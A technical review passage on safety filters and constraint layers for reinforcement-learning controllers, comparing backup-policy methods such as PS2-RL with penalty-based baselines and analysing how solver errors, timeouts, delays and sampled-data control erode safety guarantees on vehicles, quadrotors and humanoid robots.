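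The argument also works for some learned models. The filter in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) predicts a region of possible states at each step, and the whole final region must fit inside a robust terminal set. The proof assumes that a suitable terminal controller exists and that the model's predicted uncertainty at the end of the plan stays below a fixed cap.

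### Simulating a fallback controller

With a *backup policy*, the filter doesn't have to search for a plan. The designer fixes one fallback controller, such as full braking, and the filter simulates what that controller would do. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of using the simulation.

*Model predictive shielding* simulates the network's policy for one time step and the backup policy after that. If the simulated run stays safe and ends in a known invariant set, the network keeps control for that step. Otherwise the backup policy takes over.

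This rule can intervene needlessly. Suppose the vehicle is coasting at 10 m/s and must not stop on a railway crossing 25.5 to 40 metres ahead. Braking now would stop it at 25 metres, but braking a tenth of a second later would stop it at 26, on the crossing, so the shield brakes at once. A second method, *gatekeeper*, tries different switching times and finds that the vehicle can coast for 2 seconds and then stop at 45 metres, so it lets the network continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the network's action alone wherever model predictive shielding does. They attribute the needless interventions to judging safety by the backup manoeuvre when the network's own policy might have remained safe.

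The third method, the *backup control barrier function*, corrects the action instead of switching controllers. It starts from a small invariant set S₀ and defines a larger *implicit* set, which contains every state from which the backup policy reaches S₀ within T seconds without breaking a constraint. This set is control-invariant because the backup policy keeps the system in it. The barrier function h(x) needs no explicit formula, because it is computed by simulating the backup policy from x for T seconds. Its value is the smallest safety margin during that run, including the margin by which the run ends inside S₀.

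The vehicle at 6 metres and 4 m/s shows how the simulation produces constraints on the action. Under full braking, its distance from the wall after τ seconds is

p(τ) = 6 − 4τ + τ²,

until it stops after 2 seconds, with 2 metres left. If the controller instead applies u for a brief time dt, the vehicle's speed ends up (u + 2)dt higher, and the predicted distance at τ falls by τ(u + 2)dt. The barrier condition for that predicted distance is

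−τ(u + 2) + γp(τ) ≥ 0, or u ≤ γp(τ)/τ − 2.

With γ = 1, the limit is 1 at τ = 1 and −1 at τ = 2. The strictest limit, −1, matches the one from h = d − v²/4, but here the designer supplied only d ≥ 0 and a braking policy. The action also appears directly in the condition, so a high-order barrier is unnecessary. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds in general under a mild controllability assumption.

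The program always has a solution because the backup action, u = −2, satisfies every constraint. With this action, the first term in the same formula is zero at every τ, which leaves γp(τ) ≥ 0. This holds because the simulated run is safe. The backup action also satisfies a similar condition that keeps the end of the run inside S₀, and it is within the actuator limits because the backup policy is.

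For a more complicated machine, software calculates how each simulated state would change if the present state changed. The simulation does not depend on u, so the constraints are linear in u and the layer solves a quadratic program. In practice, the layer checks the constraints only at a finite set of times τ. Chen and colleagues note that a bound on how quickly the simulated run can change also bounds the error this introduces.

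### PS2-RL: learning the fallback

The size of the implicit set depends on the backup policy. In June 2026, Yun and colleagues introduced PS2-RL, which trains this policy by reinforcement learning and then trains a second policy to perform the task through the resulting layer. They tested it on a simulated vehicle in a lane and on a quadrotor with ten state variables. The quadrotor had to stay below a 3-metre ceiling while following a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 metres.

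The construction begins with a small certified base region around a steady state, such as hovering. Near that state the dynamics are almost linear, so a standard linear controller stabilizes the machine, and a quadratic function of the error falls over time. The states where this function is below a small threshold form an ellipsoid that the machine does not leave. The ellipsoid has to lie inside the safety limits, and the linear controller must not exceed the actuator limits there. In the lane task, the vehicle may stray up to 1.8 metres from the centre, but the base region reaches only 0.21 metres. The quadrotor's base region extends up to 2.49 metres. The paper gives figures for the safety and actuator limits of both machines, but to show that they stay inside their ellipsoids it relies on a theorem that some small enough ellipsoid works. The theorem does not establish that the chosen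 ellipsoids are small enough.

The *return policy* then learns to reach the base region from outside it. The reward for a run is βᴺ if it arrives after N steps and zero if it breaks a constraint first. With β = 0.92, the reward is 0.43 for arriving in 10 steps and 0.19 for arriving in 20, so the policy learns to return quickly. After training, its weights stay fixed. The complete backup policy uses the return policy outside the base region and the linear controller inside it.

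The last part is a differentiable projection layer for the task policy. At each time step, the layer builds its constraints by simulating the backup policy from the current state.

The return policy needs no certificate because the method never assumes that it works. A state belongs to the implicit set only if the simulation from that state reaches the base region safely, so a badly trained return policy shrinks the set but does not make it unsafe. Yun and colleagues start the system only in states that pass the simulation, and the constraints keep it among such states afterwards. This argument requires an exact deterministic model, an invariant base region, and sufficiently frequent checks and control updates.

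For the lane task, Yun and colleagues tested about 4.9 million states with a backup horizon of 1 second. The learned policy returned safely from 32.6% of the states outside the base region, compared with 22.7% for the linear controller alone. A safe return is impossible from some of the other states, whatever the policy. In a separate test, they trained a new return policy for a 3-second horizon and used a reachability calculation to check the set of states from which it could return safely. That set covered 98.18% of the largest control-invariant set, but this figure applies only to states with a speed of 5 m/s.

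The quadrotor's states can't be covered with a grid, so the evaluation used states sampled near the loop. The quadrotor could return from 60% of these states with a hand-designed policy and from 84% with the learned one. Near the ceiling, these figures were 35.5% and 69.3%.

The next table gives the computing costs on one graphics processor. The third column adds two side walls to the ceiling.

| | Lane | Quadrotor, ceiling | Quadrotor, ceiling and walls |
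|---|---|---|---|
| inequalities per action | 89 | 110 | 312 |
| training the return policy | 14 minutes | 40 minutes | 43 minutes |
| training the task policy | 4.35 hours | 12.75 hours | 14.38 hours |
| computing one action | 0.34 ms | 0.62 ms | 0.82 ms |
| time between actions | 50 ms | 20 ms | 20 ms |

Most of the inequalities come from the simulation. The quadrotor's 2-second run has 101 points, each with one inequality for the ceiling. The end of the run adds one more and the limits on the four commands add eight, for a total of 110. With the walls included, each point has three inequalities. This nearly tripled the total but raised the time per action by only 31.9%, because the program still had just four unknowns.

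### The price of a larger safe set

A small certified set keeps the system safe but also stops it from doing other things that would have been safe. In the lane task, replacing PS2-RL's hand-designed backup policy with the learned one reduced the typical tracking error from 0.97 to 0.53 metres. On the quadrotor, the error fell from 1.34 to 0.59 metres. All four versions stayed safe in every test run.

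The designer can enlarge the set by using a longer horizon or a better backup policy. The table shows both options for the vehicle approaching a wall, where the base region is standing still and there is one distance constraint for every tenth of a second.

| Backup policy | Horizon | Highest permitted speed | Distance needed at 4 m/s | Distance constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake at 2 m/s² | 2 s | 4 m/s | 4 m | 21 |
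| brake at 2 m/s² | 5 s | 10 m/s | 4 m | 51 |
| brake at 1 m/s² | 5 s | 5 m/s | 8 m | 51 |
| brake at 2 m/s² | 10 s | 20 m/s | 4 m | 101 |

A longer horizon adds constraints and simulation time at every step. In the lane task, the 3-second horizon that nearly recovered the largest set at 5 m/s would need 249 inequalities per action instead of 89. According to Yun and colleagues, the computation needed to simulate the run and its sensitivities grows at most with the cube of the number of state variables, far more slowly than the exponential growth of a grid. A better backup policy enlarges the set without adding any constraints, so almost all the extra computation happens during training.

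## Layers and penalties compared in experiments

Yun and colleagues compared PS2-RL, whose layer relies on a learned backup policy, with six other methods on the lane and quadrotor tasks. Two of these subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for every step outside the safety limits, 1 in one method and 1,000 in the other. SAC-Lagrangian and CPO train the policy with a cost limit of zero. The other two, a barrier filter and model predictive shielding, correct actions at run time. The researchers trained each method with ten random seeds and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes. An episode counted as safe only if every state met every limit.

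The errors in the table are root-mean-square distances from the reference path, averaged over the middle half of the ten policies. In the lane task they measure only sideways distance.

| Method | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Error | Worst violation | Lane: safe episodes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m | 0.62 m | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| large penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m | 0.004 m | 100% | 1.11 m |
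| SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 1.94 m | 1.79 m | 30.0% | 0.52 m |
| CPO | 70.0% | 10.62 m | 2.41 m | 64.2% | 2.51 m |
| barrier filter | 100% | 3.71 m | 0 | 100% | 1.75 m |
| model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m | 0 | 97.8% | 0.68 m |
| PS2-RL | 100% | 0.59 m | 0 | 100% | 0.53 m |

The large penalty was almost as safe as the layer. Its quadrotor policies never rose more than 4 millimetres above the ceiling, so training with a ceiling one centimetre lower might have prevented every failure in the tests. Its lane policies had no failures. The layer's tracking error was about half as large on both tasks. The layer's other advantage is the proof for PS2-RL, which covers any network placed in front of the layer. For the large-penalty lane policies, ten thousand safe episodes suggest only that they fail in fewer than about 0.03% of episodes like those in the test.

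In the lane task, the reference path weaves 2.5 metres to either side, but the vehicle may stray only 1.8 metres, so any policy that stays in the lane has an error of at least 0.35 metres. Policies trained with the small penalty or the Lagrangian method usually left the lane, which could have reduced their error by letting them follow the path more closely. They still tracked the path no better than PS2-RL, which stayed in the lane.

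CPO's 70% on the quadrotor overstates how well it performed. Its average error was more than 10 metres on a loop 3 metres across. The task has a ceiling but no floor, so a quadrotor that falls away from the loop counts as safe. Results also varied greatly between training runs. For CPO, the Lagrangian method and the small penalty, at least one of the ten policies on each task broke a limit in all 1,000 of its test episodes.

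Several conditions favoured PS2-RL. The dynamics were deterministic, and the layer used the same equations as the simulator, while the soft methods had no model. The quadrotor's backup policy was also trained for 5 million simulated steps before the task policy was trained for 1.5 million, and the baselines matched only the settings of the second stage. Yun and colleagues ran the baselines themselves and tried only two penalty weights, 1 and 1,000. A weight in between might have given better tracking without much loss of safety. Dalal and colleagues, by comparison, tried six widths for the penalty zone. The cost limit of zero was also a poor setting for the Lagrangian method, because its multiplier can then never fall.

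Yun and colleagues treated the other hard methods somewhat better, trying six rate constants for the barrier filter and giving model predictive shielding a longer horizon than their own layer. The barrier filter still tracked badly on the quadrotor because its high-order condition could correct only the thrust. The rotation commands did not appear in the condition because tilting affects height less directly than thrust does.

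### Results on shared benchmarks

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 47 papers on methods with hard guarantees and sorted the methods into projection, masking and action replacement. Replacement, the most common, swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, not necessarily the nearest. The researchers then compared the three groups on a pendulum and on a quadrotor flying in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms and ten seeds. All three groups used the same set of safe states, so a larger set could not explain a difference in performance. In the PS2-RL comparison, by contrast, each hard method had a different safe set.

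Few papers in the survey compared the groups directly. Brosowsky and colleagues found that masking learned slightly faster than projection in a driving task. Ceusters and colleagues, working on energy systems, found that replacing an unsafe action with a fixed fallback gave better results than replacing it with a random safe action. Both kinds of replacement also performed better than an unprotected learner early in training.

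Most recent comparisons of soft methods use Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. It provides no model of the dynamics, and in two of its tasks the policy receives 40 or 72 sensor readings, so an engineer cannot simply write down a barrier function. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that no method it tested came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. PPO-Lagrangian often ended with poor reward, poor safety or both. CPO was safer on some of these tasks but often earned a negative reward. In *CRAX* (2026), a PPO-Lagrangian policy for a four-legged robot earned a reward close to 3,000 while its cost oscillated around the limit of 25, similar to the cycle in the one-line multiplier example.

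Results were similar in a separate suite, Bullet Safety-Gym. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) measured a violation rate of 20.8% for PPO-Lagrangian in a driving task. With added danger signals from a vision-language model, the rate was 19.8%, which was not a detectable improvement.

Some shields override risky actions in these environments without an exact model. *RECREG* (2026) compares two of them, AMBS and DEEP-RECREG, with an augmented Lagrangian method and DreamerV3, which ignored the constraint. Each result is an average over five seeds.

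| Method | Easier navigation: return | Violation rate | Harder navigation: return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 22.2 | 5.6% | 20.6 | 18.8% |
| augmented Lagrangian | 19.1 | 1.1% | 12.7 | 3.4% |
| DEEP-RECREG | 17.3 | 0.5% | 7.9 | 2.1% |
| AMBS | 16.7 | 0.4% | 6.4 | 1.3% |

In both tasks, methods with fewer violations also had lower returns, and no method eliminated violations entirely. Overriding actions therefore does not guarantee that a constraint holds when the component that decides which actions to override can be wrong.

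*Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) replaces the exact projection with a trained network. The network learned from 100,000 examples of states and actions, about half of them unsafe, collected with a random policy. On two Safety Gymnasium tasks, the method's cost and reward varied less than those of any other method compared. However, an action counted as safe if it caused no immediate collision. This limit checks only the next state, so it detects danger too late for a vehicle that brakes slowly.

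### Whether safety costs performance

The *RECREG* results suggest a trade-off between safety and reward. The theorem of Oh and colleagues, mentioned earlier, shows that filtering does not have to cause one. It assumes a *perfect* filter φ, which changes an action only if it could lead out of the largest control-invariant set, and then substitutes one that cannot. If K(x) is the set of actions that cannot lead out, the best achievable value V in the filtered environment satisfies

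V(x) = maxᵤ [r(x, φ(x, u)) + γE V(x′)],

where the next state x′ follows from the filtered action φ(x, u). The value of the best safe policy satisfies

V(x) = max over u in K(x) of [r(x, u) + γE V(x′)].

As u ranges over all actions, φ(x, u) takes every value in K(x) and no others. The two maxima are over the same set of executed actions, so the two values are equal. So if training gets within ε of the best return in the filtered environment, the policy and filter together are within ε of the best safe policy's return.

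The theorem compares the filtered policy with the best safe policy, which may perform much worse than the best unsafe one, because a constraint that conflicts with the task limits performance whatever method enforces it. In the lane task, no filter could bring the error below 0.35 metres, although a vehicle free to leave the lane could follow the path exactly.

The assumption of a perfect filter is the hardest to meet. If the filter for the vehicle approaching a wall were designed for braking at 1 m/s² when the vehicle can brake at 2 m/s², it would limit the speed to 7.1 m/s at 25 metres from the wall, although 10 m/s is safe. The hand-designed backup policy in PS2-RL also hurt performance, with more than twice the quadrotor error of the learned one.

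Disturbances must also be bounded. If wind gusts follow a normal distribution, a gust of any size is possible, so no action can guarantee the vehicle's safety. The largest control-invariant set is therefore empty, and the theorem does not apply.

A further assumption is that the learning algorithm would converge without the filter and still explores enough with it. Oh and colleagues cite convergence proofs for methods such as Q-learning with a table of values, but training a neural network rarely meets the conditions of those proofs. A filter can also reduce exploration by changing most proposed actions to the same one. In Markgraf and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the layer kept the pendulum safe, but the A2C policy did not learn to balance it.

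Oh and colleagues tested the idea on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a simulated two-wheel-drive car. In one, the car had to reach a goal among four pillars, and in the other, drive quickly around a circle. Walls surrounded the car in both. They trained a fallback policy and built two filters from it. The first uses a network's estimate of whether a state is safe. The second simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepts the action only if the car comes to a stop without hitting anything.

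With the simulating filter, the car had no violations while learning either task, across five seeds. The filter with a learned estimate allowed some, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary SAC learner whose episodes ended at the first violation. On the goal task, both filtered policies matched SAC's return, and CPO did so only after much longer training. On the circle task, the policy with the simulating filter learned faster and reached a significantly higher final return than any other method. Oh and colleagues suggest that unprotected exploration is especially wasteful on this task because the car moves fast near the walls.

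These results support the claim that a filter need not hurt learning, but neither filter was perfect in the theorem's sense. The simulating filter also used the simulator itself as its model, so the model had no errors. The violation counts exclude violations during the fallback policy's training, which took 2 million steps, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 for each task policy.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) found that frequent interventions by a safety filter during training caused abrupt shifts in the data, which made learning unstable and sometimes caused it to diverge. The paper still favours building in prior knowledge about safety over learning from violations. In the same tests, a Lagrangian method had between 24 and about 263,000 violations, depending on the task.

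### Adding the layer after training

An engineer can also train a policy without constraints and add the layer afterwards. Yun and colleagues tested this on the quadrotor. They chose the PS2-RL policy that tracked best out of their ten and attached the layer to the network from which its training had started. That network could fly the loop but had been trained without the ceiling constraint. With the layer, it was safe in all 1,000 test episodes, as the proof implies.

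The policy with the layer added only at the end flew much less accurately, however. Its errors in position, velocity and orientation were 69% to 82% higher than those of the policy trained through the layer. Some of that difference may come from the extra training, because the experiment did not include a network trained for equally long without the layer. The comparison also covers only one of the ten policies.

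A policy that has never met its filter may keep proposing a forbidden action while the filter keeps stopping it. The resulting rapid back-and-forth is called *chattering*. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, studied three ways to prepare a policy for a predictive safety filter:

- filtering the actions during training as well;
- subtracting a penalty from the reward for each correction;
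- starting each episode from a state in which the filter can find a safe plan.

To choose starting states for which the filter has a solution, the software draws a random state, runs the filter's optimization, and draws again if it finds no solution. Penalizing the squared size of the correction worked best in the experiments. A correction is a more useful signal than a violation because it comes before any harm and shows how far the proposed action was from a safe one.

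In simulation and on a small Crazyflie drone, these changes eliminated violations during training, improved final performance, and reduced chattering and the data needed. A drone policy trained without the filter tracked its path poorly once the filter was switched on. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues warn that a policy trained behind a filter may come to depend on it. They accept this because they intend the filter to stay on.

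Training with the filter may still not be enough if the policy cannot observe the constraint. Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026), in *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, give the example of a robot reaching past a ball. If the ball's position is not an input to the network, the network outputs the same movement whether the ball is just left or just right of the hand's path. A penalty for corrections cannot teach it which way to move. The theorem of Oh and colleagues does not cover this case either, because it assumes that the policy can observe the full state on which the filter's decision depends.

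Mohnot and colleagues started with two existing networks, TWIST2 and SONIC, that turn a reference motion into joint commands for a humanoid robot. Their method, CoFiT, trains such a network further with a barrier filter switched on. The network receives the distance to the nearest constraint, the speed at which the robot is approaching it, and the changes in the action that would move the robot away, along with a short history of this information and of the filter's corrections. The reward penalizes corrections, proposed actions that break the barrier condition, and use of the filter's slack variable.

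The table shows the share of time in violation and the average tracking error in simulated household scenes. The filter was on during every test.

| Further training | TWIST2: violation | Error | SONIC: violation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| without the filter | 23.75% | 4.08 cm | 20.45% | 7.11 cm |
| with the filter | 19.31% | 3.77 cm | 14.20% | 12.63 cm |
| with the filter and penalties | 15.48% | 5.45 cm | 13.38% | 13.57 cm |
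| with the filter and constraint information | 5.01% | 3.54 cm | 12.40% | 12.53 cm |
| CoFiT (all of these) | 1.71% | 4.33 cm | 11.27% | 13.07 cm |

For TWIST2, information about the constraint reduced violations far more than the penalties did, without increasing the tracking error. For SONIC, the improvement was smaller, and training with the filter raised the tracking error by more than 5 centimetres. Some extra error was unavoidable because the obstacles overlapped the reference motions. Mohnot and colleagues suspect that SONIC also did worse because it had no feedback about its position in the room, but they did not test this.

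On a real Unitree G1 robot reaching toward a basketball, CoFiT reduced TWIST2's time in violation from 46.85% to 8.13%. The operator stopped five of the ten runs with the original training because the robot was thrashing violently, but stopped none of the ten with CoFiT. For SONIC, time in violation fell from 7.64% to 5.24%, but the tracking error more than doubled. These percentages include time spent inside a safety buffer of about 4 centimetres around the ball. The hardware baseline was trained without the filter, so the trials do not separate the effect of CoFiT's extra information from the effect of training with the filter on.

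Even the best of these policy-filter combinations sometimes broke the constraint. The filter can use its slack variable to relax a barrier condition, the robot holds each command for 0.02 seconds, and its real dynamics differ from the model. Mohnot and colleagues therefore measure safety by experiment and do not claim an unconditional guarantee.

### Removing the layer after training

Yun and colleagues also switched off the layer in the fully trained PS2-RL quadrotor policy. Without it, the quadrotor crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, by an average of 0.49 metres at its highest point. It also followed the loop less accurately. Its position error rose from 0.50 to 0.84 metres, and its velocity and orientation errors more than tripled.

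This is expected from how the network was trained. The reward measured only tracking, and the layer made every executed action safe, so proposing a forbidden action did not lower the reward as long as the corrected action tracked the loop well. The network had learned which proposals lead to good flight after correction, so the safety guarantee applies only to the network and layer together.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, set out to train a policy that remains safe without its filter. During training, a barrier filter corrects each action and the reward includes an extra term. For a linear constraint g·u ≤ C, this term is

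min(C − g·u_prop, 0) + exp(−‖u_prop − u‖²/σ²) − 1,

where u is the corrected action and σ sets how quickly the second part grows with the size of the correction. A permitted proposal leaves the reward unchanged. With the constraint 3u₁ + 4u₂ ≤ 2 and σ = 0.5, the proposal (1, 1) lowers the reward by about 6 and the proposal (4, 5) lowers it by 31. The filter turns both into (0.4, 0.2), so the extra term counteracts action aliasing.

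Yang and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately on a simulated robot that must reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives the share of 1,000 random layouts in which the robot succeeded.

| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| neither | not tested | 51.4% |

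When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy that never had any protection. The filter prevented collisions during training, so the policy never learned to avoid them. This agrees with the PS2-RL result and the warning about dependence on the filter.

When tested without a filter, the policy trained with both the filter and the safety reward did about as well as the one trained with the safety reward alone. Their success rates differed by 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the safety that remained came from the reward, which is a soft method. Training with the filter did help when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion, with 91.7% of runs succeeding compared with 87.6% for the safety reward alone. It also prevented collisions during training, which would matter if the policy were trained on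 a real machine.

Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran it without a filter. The robot located obstacles with a depth camera and steered around them even when its commands directed it into them. It also climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high, on which a policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled. They argue for leaving the filter out because noisy state estimates make one hard to run on a humanoid, which also has little time and computing power to spare. They present the runs as demonstrations and give no failure rate.

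The paper's theorem shows that a barrier filter designed for continuous time still works in a simulation with short time steps, apart from an error that vanishes as the steps get shorter. The theorem models the robot as a point whose velocity can be set directly. It does not cover the robot without its filter. In that case, nothing in the controller's construction prevents a forbidden action, so the constraint is soft.

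The remaining claim is statistical and applies to a particular network in particular conditions. To show with 95% confidence that the network fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, an engineer needs about 3,000 test runs without a failure, in conditions that match those of use, and has to repeat the tests after any further training. With a layer like PS2-RL's, the proof remains valid after further training of the task policy, provided that its assumptions about the machine still hold.

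## What happens when the solver is inexact or runs out of time

Safety proofs for constraint layers generally assume that the layer solves its optimization problem exactly and applies the answer immediately. A real solver stops when the error is small enough or time runs out. The machine keeps moving while the solver works, and the controller then holds the new action until the next update. Each departure from the assumptions reduces the safety margin, and an engineer can often calculate how much margin to reserve. The worst cases occur when the solver returns a bad answer without a warning, or returns no number.

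### The effect of a small error

Suppose that each action misses the barrier condition by at most e, so that

ḣ ≥ −γh − e.

Let z = h + e/γ. Then ż = ḣ ≥ −γz, which is the original barrier condition applied to z. By the earlier proof, z stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative, and therefore

h(t) ≥ −e/γ.

The barrier h can fall toward −e/γ but not below it. For the vehicle approaching a wall, h is the distance that would remain after full braking. If e is 0.01 m/s, h can fall to −1 centimetre with γ = 1 and to −10 centimetres with γ = 0.1, so a smaller γ makes the layer more sensitive to solver errors. With γ = 0.1, the errors would have to point the same way for 10 seconds to bring h 63% of the way to −10 centimetres.

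The remedy is to require ḣ ≥ −γh + e, which tightens the constraint by e. An action that violates this stricter condition by up to e still satisfies the original one.

Ordinary tolerances are small enough that this has little downside. Grontas and colleagues treat a violation of up to 0.001 as acceptable for a modest-accuracy solution and see little benefit in going below 0.00001. With γ = 1, these values correspond to a millimetre and a hundredth of a millimetre for the vehicle. However, the tolerance has to apply to the constraint in its original units. Dividing both sides of an inequality by 100 before solving makes the same tolerance 100 times looser, and many solvers, including Πnet, rescale the constraints to converge faster.

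### Stopping before the solver has converged

The error bound e is known only if the solver reaches its tolerance. Goertzen and colleagues prove that the squared violation in their iterative layer shrinks exponentially with the number of iterations, under assumptions about the smoothness and slope of the constraints. If each iteration halves the violation, it falls from 5 to below 0.01 in nine iterations. For nonlinear constraints, engineers rarely know the convergence rate for every state the machine might reach, so they cap the number of iterations to meet the deadline.

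*Self-Supervised Path Planning in Unstructured Environments via Global-Guided Differentiable Hard Constraint Projection* (Wang, Fang and Zhang, 2026) uses such a cap. A network proposes a path for a car among eight random obstacles, and a layer then corrects the path to avoid collisions and to limit its curvature and the spacing of its points. Each round replaces the constraints with linear approximations and makes the smallest change to the path that satisfies those approximations, as in Newton's method. The layer stops when the largest violation is below 0.001 or after 50 rounds.

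Capping the number of solver rounds limits the computing time but not the size of the constraint violation. Suppose that the curvature κ must satisfy κ² ≤ 1 and the network outputs 3. The solver's successive values are 3, 1.67, 1.13, 1.008 and 1.00003, so stopping after two rounds would leave the curvature 13% over the limit. With many coupled constraints, convergence may be much slower or fail altogether.

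The researchers tested four caps across 20,000 scenarios, using a small computer of the kind found in robots. A run succeeded if the path came within 1 metre of the goal without a collision. The curvature score is 1 only if every point on the path is within the limit.

| Maximum rounds | Time | Success | Curvature score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 43 ms | 87.01% | 0.9872 |
| 50 | 94 ms | 88.75% | 0.9885 |
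| 80 | 125 ms | 89.58% | 0.9889 |
| 100 | 136 ms | 89.84% | 0.9890 |

A network trained with penalties and no layer succeeded in only 55.22% of scenarios, so the layer was clearly useful, but that network had a better curvature score, 0.9976. The stopping tolerance alone could not lower the score below about 0.994, which suggests that the layer often reached its cap with the curvature still over the limit. Wang and colleagues call their constraints hard, but an answer returned at the cap is not guaranteed to satisfy them.

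Some solvers avoid this problem by staying inside the permitted set throughout. For the vehicle at 6 metres and 4 m/s, the layer allows no acceleration above −1. Suppose one solver starts from full braking at −2, another starts from the network's proposal of 1.5, and each halves its distance to −1 in every step. After three steps, the first has reached −1.125, which is permitted but brakes slightly more than necessary. The second has reached −0.69, which is still above the limit.

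*Robust-to-early-termination* methods apply this idea to larger problems. *Implementing Optimization-Based Control Tasks in Cyber-Physical Systems With Limited Computing Capacity* (2022) describes a solver that follows a continuous path toward the optimum. A penalty that grows without limit near each boundary keeps the path inside the permitted set, so the controller can stop solving at any time, even if the deadline is unknown in advance.

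A computer has to follow that path in separate steps, and a long step can jump over the boundary. To keep u below −1 while moving it toward 1.5, a solver could minimize

½(u − 1.5)² − 0.1 log(−1 − u).

At u = −1.5 the slope is −2.8. A gradient step of size 0.1 moves u to −1.22, which is permitted, but a step of size 0.3 moves it to −0.66, which is not. Very small steps would be safe but might make too little progress before the deadline. In *Practical Considerations for Implementing Robust-to-Early Termination Model Predictive Control*, Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025) instead adjust the step size during the computation so that no step crosses a boundary. They prove that this preserves the guarantee for linear systems and test the method on a small drone.

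The method needs a permitted plan to start from. A predictive filter can use its previous plan, shifted by one step and completed by its terminal controller. The solver also works with slightly tightened constraints, so it cannot use actions right at the original limit.

| Method | What a partial answer satisfies | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| feasible iterates | every constraint | a permitted starting plan and controlled step sizes |
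| operator splitting, as in Πnet | equalities only | enough rounds to shrink the remaining violation |
| Newton-type projection | no constraint for certain | a first guess close enough for convergence |

### Delay between measurement and action

Even an exact answer is out of date by the time the solver returns it. A vehicle moving at 4 m/s travels 0.2 metres during a 50-millisecond computation. If it is 4 metres from a wall, it must brake immediately to avoid a collision. If it coasts for those 50 milliseconds first, it has 3.8 metres left and hits the wall at 0.9 m/s despite full braking.

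The loss is greater if the previous action was to accelerate. If the vehicle starts 6 metres from the wall at 4 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² for 50 milliseconds, it ends up 5.80 metres away, moving at 4.1 m/s. Its barrier value h falls from 2 to 1.6 metres, about half because the wall is closer and half because the higher speed requires a longer stopping distance.

A delayed filter therefore has to ensure that the old action stays safe during the computation and that the new action suits the state in which it will take effect. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, derive the margin that this requires for linear systems with bounded disturbances. Let T be the longest computation time. The new action has to satisfy the barrier condition with a reserve δ when the computation starts, where

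δ > (a + b)T + κ.

Here b is the fastest rate at which the new action's reserve can shrink before the controller applies it, and a is the fastest rate at which it can shrink afterwards. The first delay uses up at most bT. That leaves enough to cover the next computation, which uses up at most aT, plus a small margin κ that gives the filter time to detect that it must start one. If the solver finishes early, the controller waits until T has passed, so the delay is always T.

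They tested the formula on a simulated spacecraft approaching a target, with a delay of 50 milliseconds. Both rates were about 0.134, so δ had to exceed 0.0144. The thrusters could provide a reserve of at most 0.0163 in every safe state, and they chose 0.0153. By the same formula, a delay of more than about 57 milliseconds would have required a reserve above 0.0163, so a slow computer can make the safety constraint impossible to satisfy in some states, even if the solver is exact.

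The filter always met the barrier condition with the reserve but violated it for part of the run without the reserve, although the spacecraft still stayed in its safe set. Ogri and colleagues also reduced the number of computations from 2,401 to 142 by starting one only when the reserve ran low or the held action differed too much from the desired one. Their proof assumes exact knowledge of the state and a known limit on computing time.

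### Motion between updates

A digital controller calculates an action and holds it until the next update. *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) points out that meeting the barrier condition only at update times does not guarantee safety.

When the vehicle is 4.1 metres away and moving at 4 m/s, h is 0.1. With γ = 20, the condition allows it to brake at only 1 m/s². If the controller holds this action for a tenth of a second, the vehicle ends up 3.705 metres away, moving at 3.9 m/s. It now needs 3.80 metres to stop, so h is about −0.1 and a collision is unavoidable. In continuous time, the layer would have increased the braking within that tenth of a second. With γ = 10, the layer would have required 1.5 m/s² from the start, and h would have stayed just above zero.

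An engineer can also keep a reserve that covers all possible motion between updates. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) predicts h at the next update and requires it to exceed the usual limit by

δ ≥ LMT,

where L bounds the slope of h, M bounds how fast the state can change, and T is now the time between updates. For the vehicle at speeds up to 4 m/s, LM is 10, so the reserve is 1 metre with ten updates per second and 10 centimetres with a hundred. The formula is cautious because it treats all motion as if it led straight toward the boundary.

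*Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) shows that, even without a reserve, the system stays in a set slightly larger than the coded safe set if the error from holding the action is small enough. This is useful only if the designer has left room between the coded safe set and the states where harm occurs.

A filter based on a backup policy also has to simulate actions being held between updates. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) defines the safe set by simulating a backup policy that updates only at fixed intervals, as it would on the machine. A simulation that corrected actions continuously could accept states from which the actual backup policy would fail.

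### Rounding errors and a solver with a fixed number of steps

Computers round most numbers to about 16 digits. The resulting errors are usually far too small to affect a robot's motion, but they can change the sign of a number close to zero. The layer may then accept an action that slightly breaks the constraint, or report that no permitted action exists when one does.

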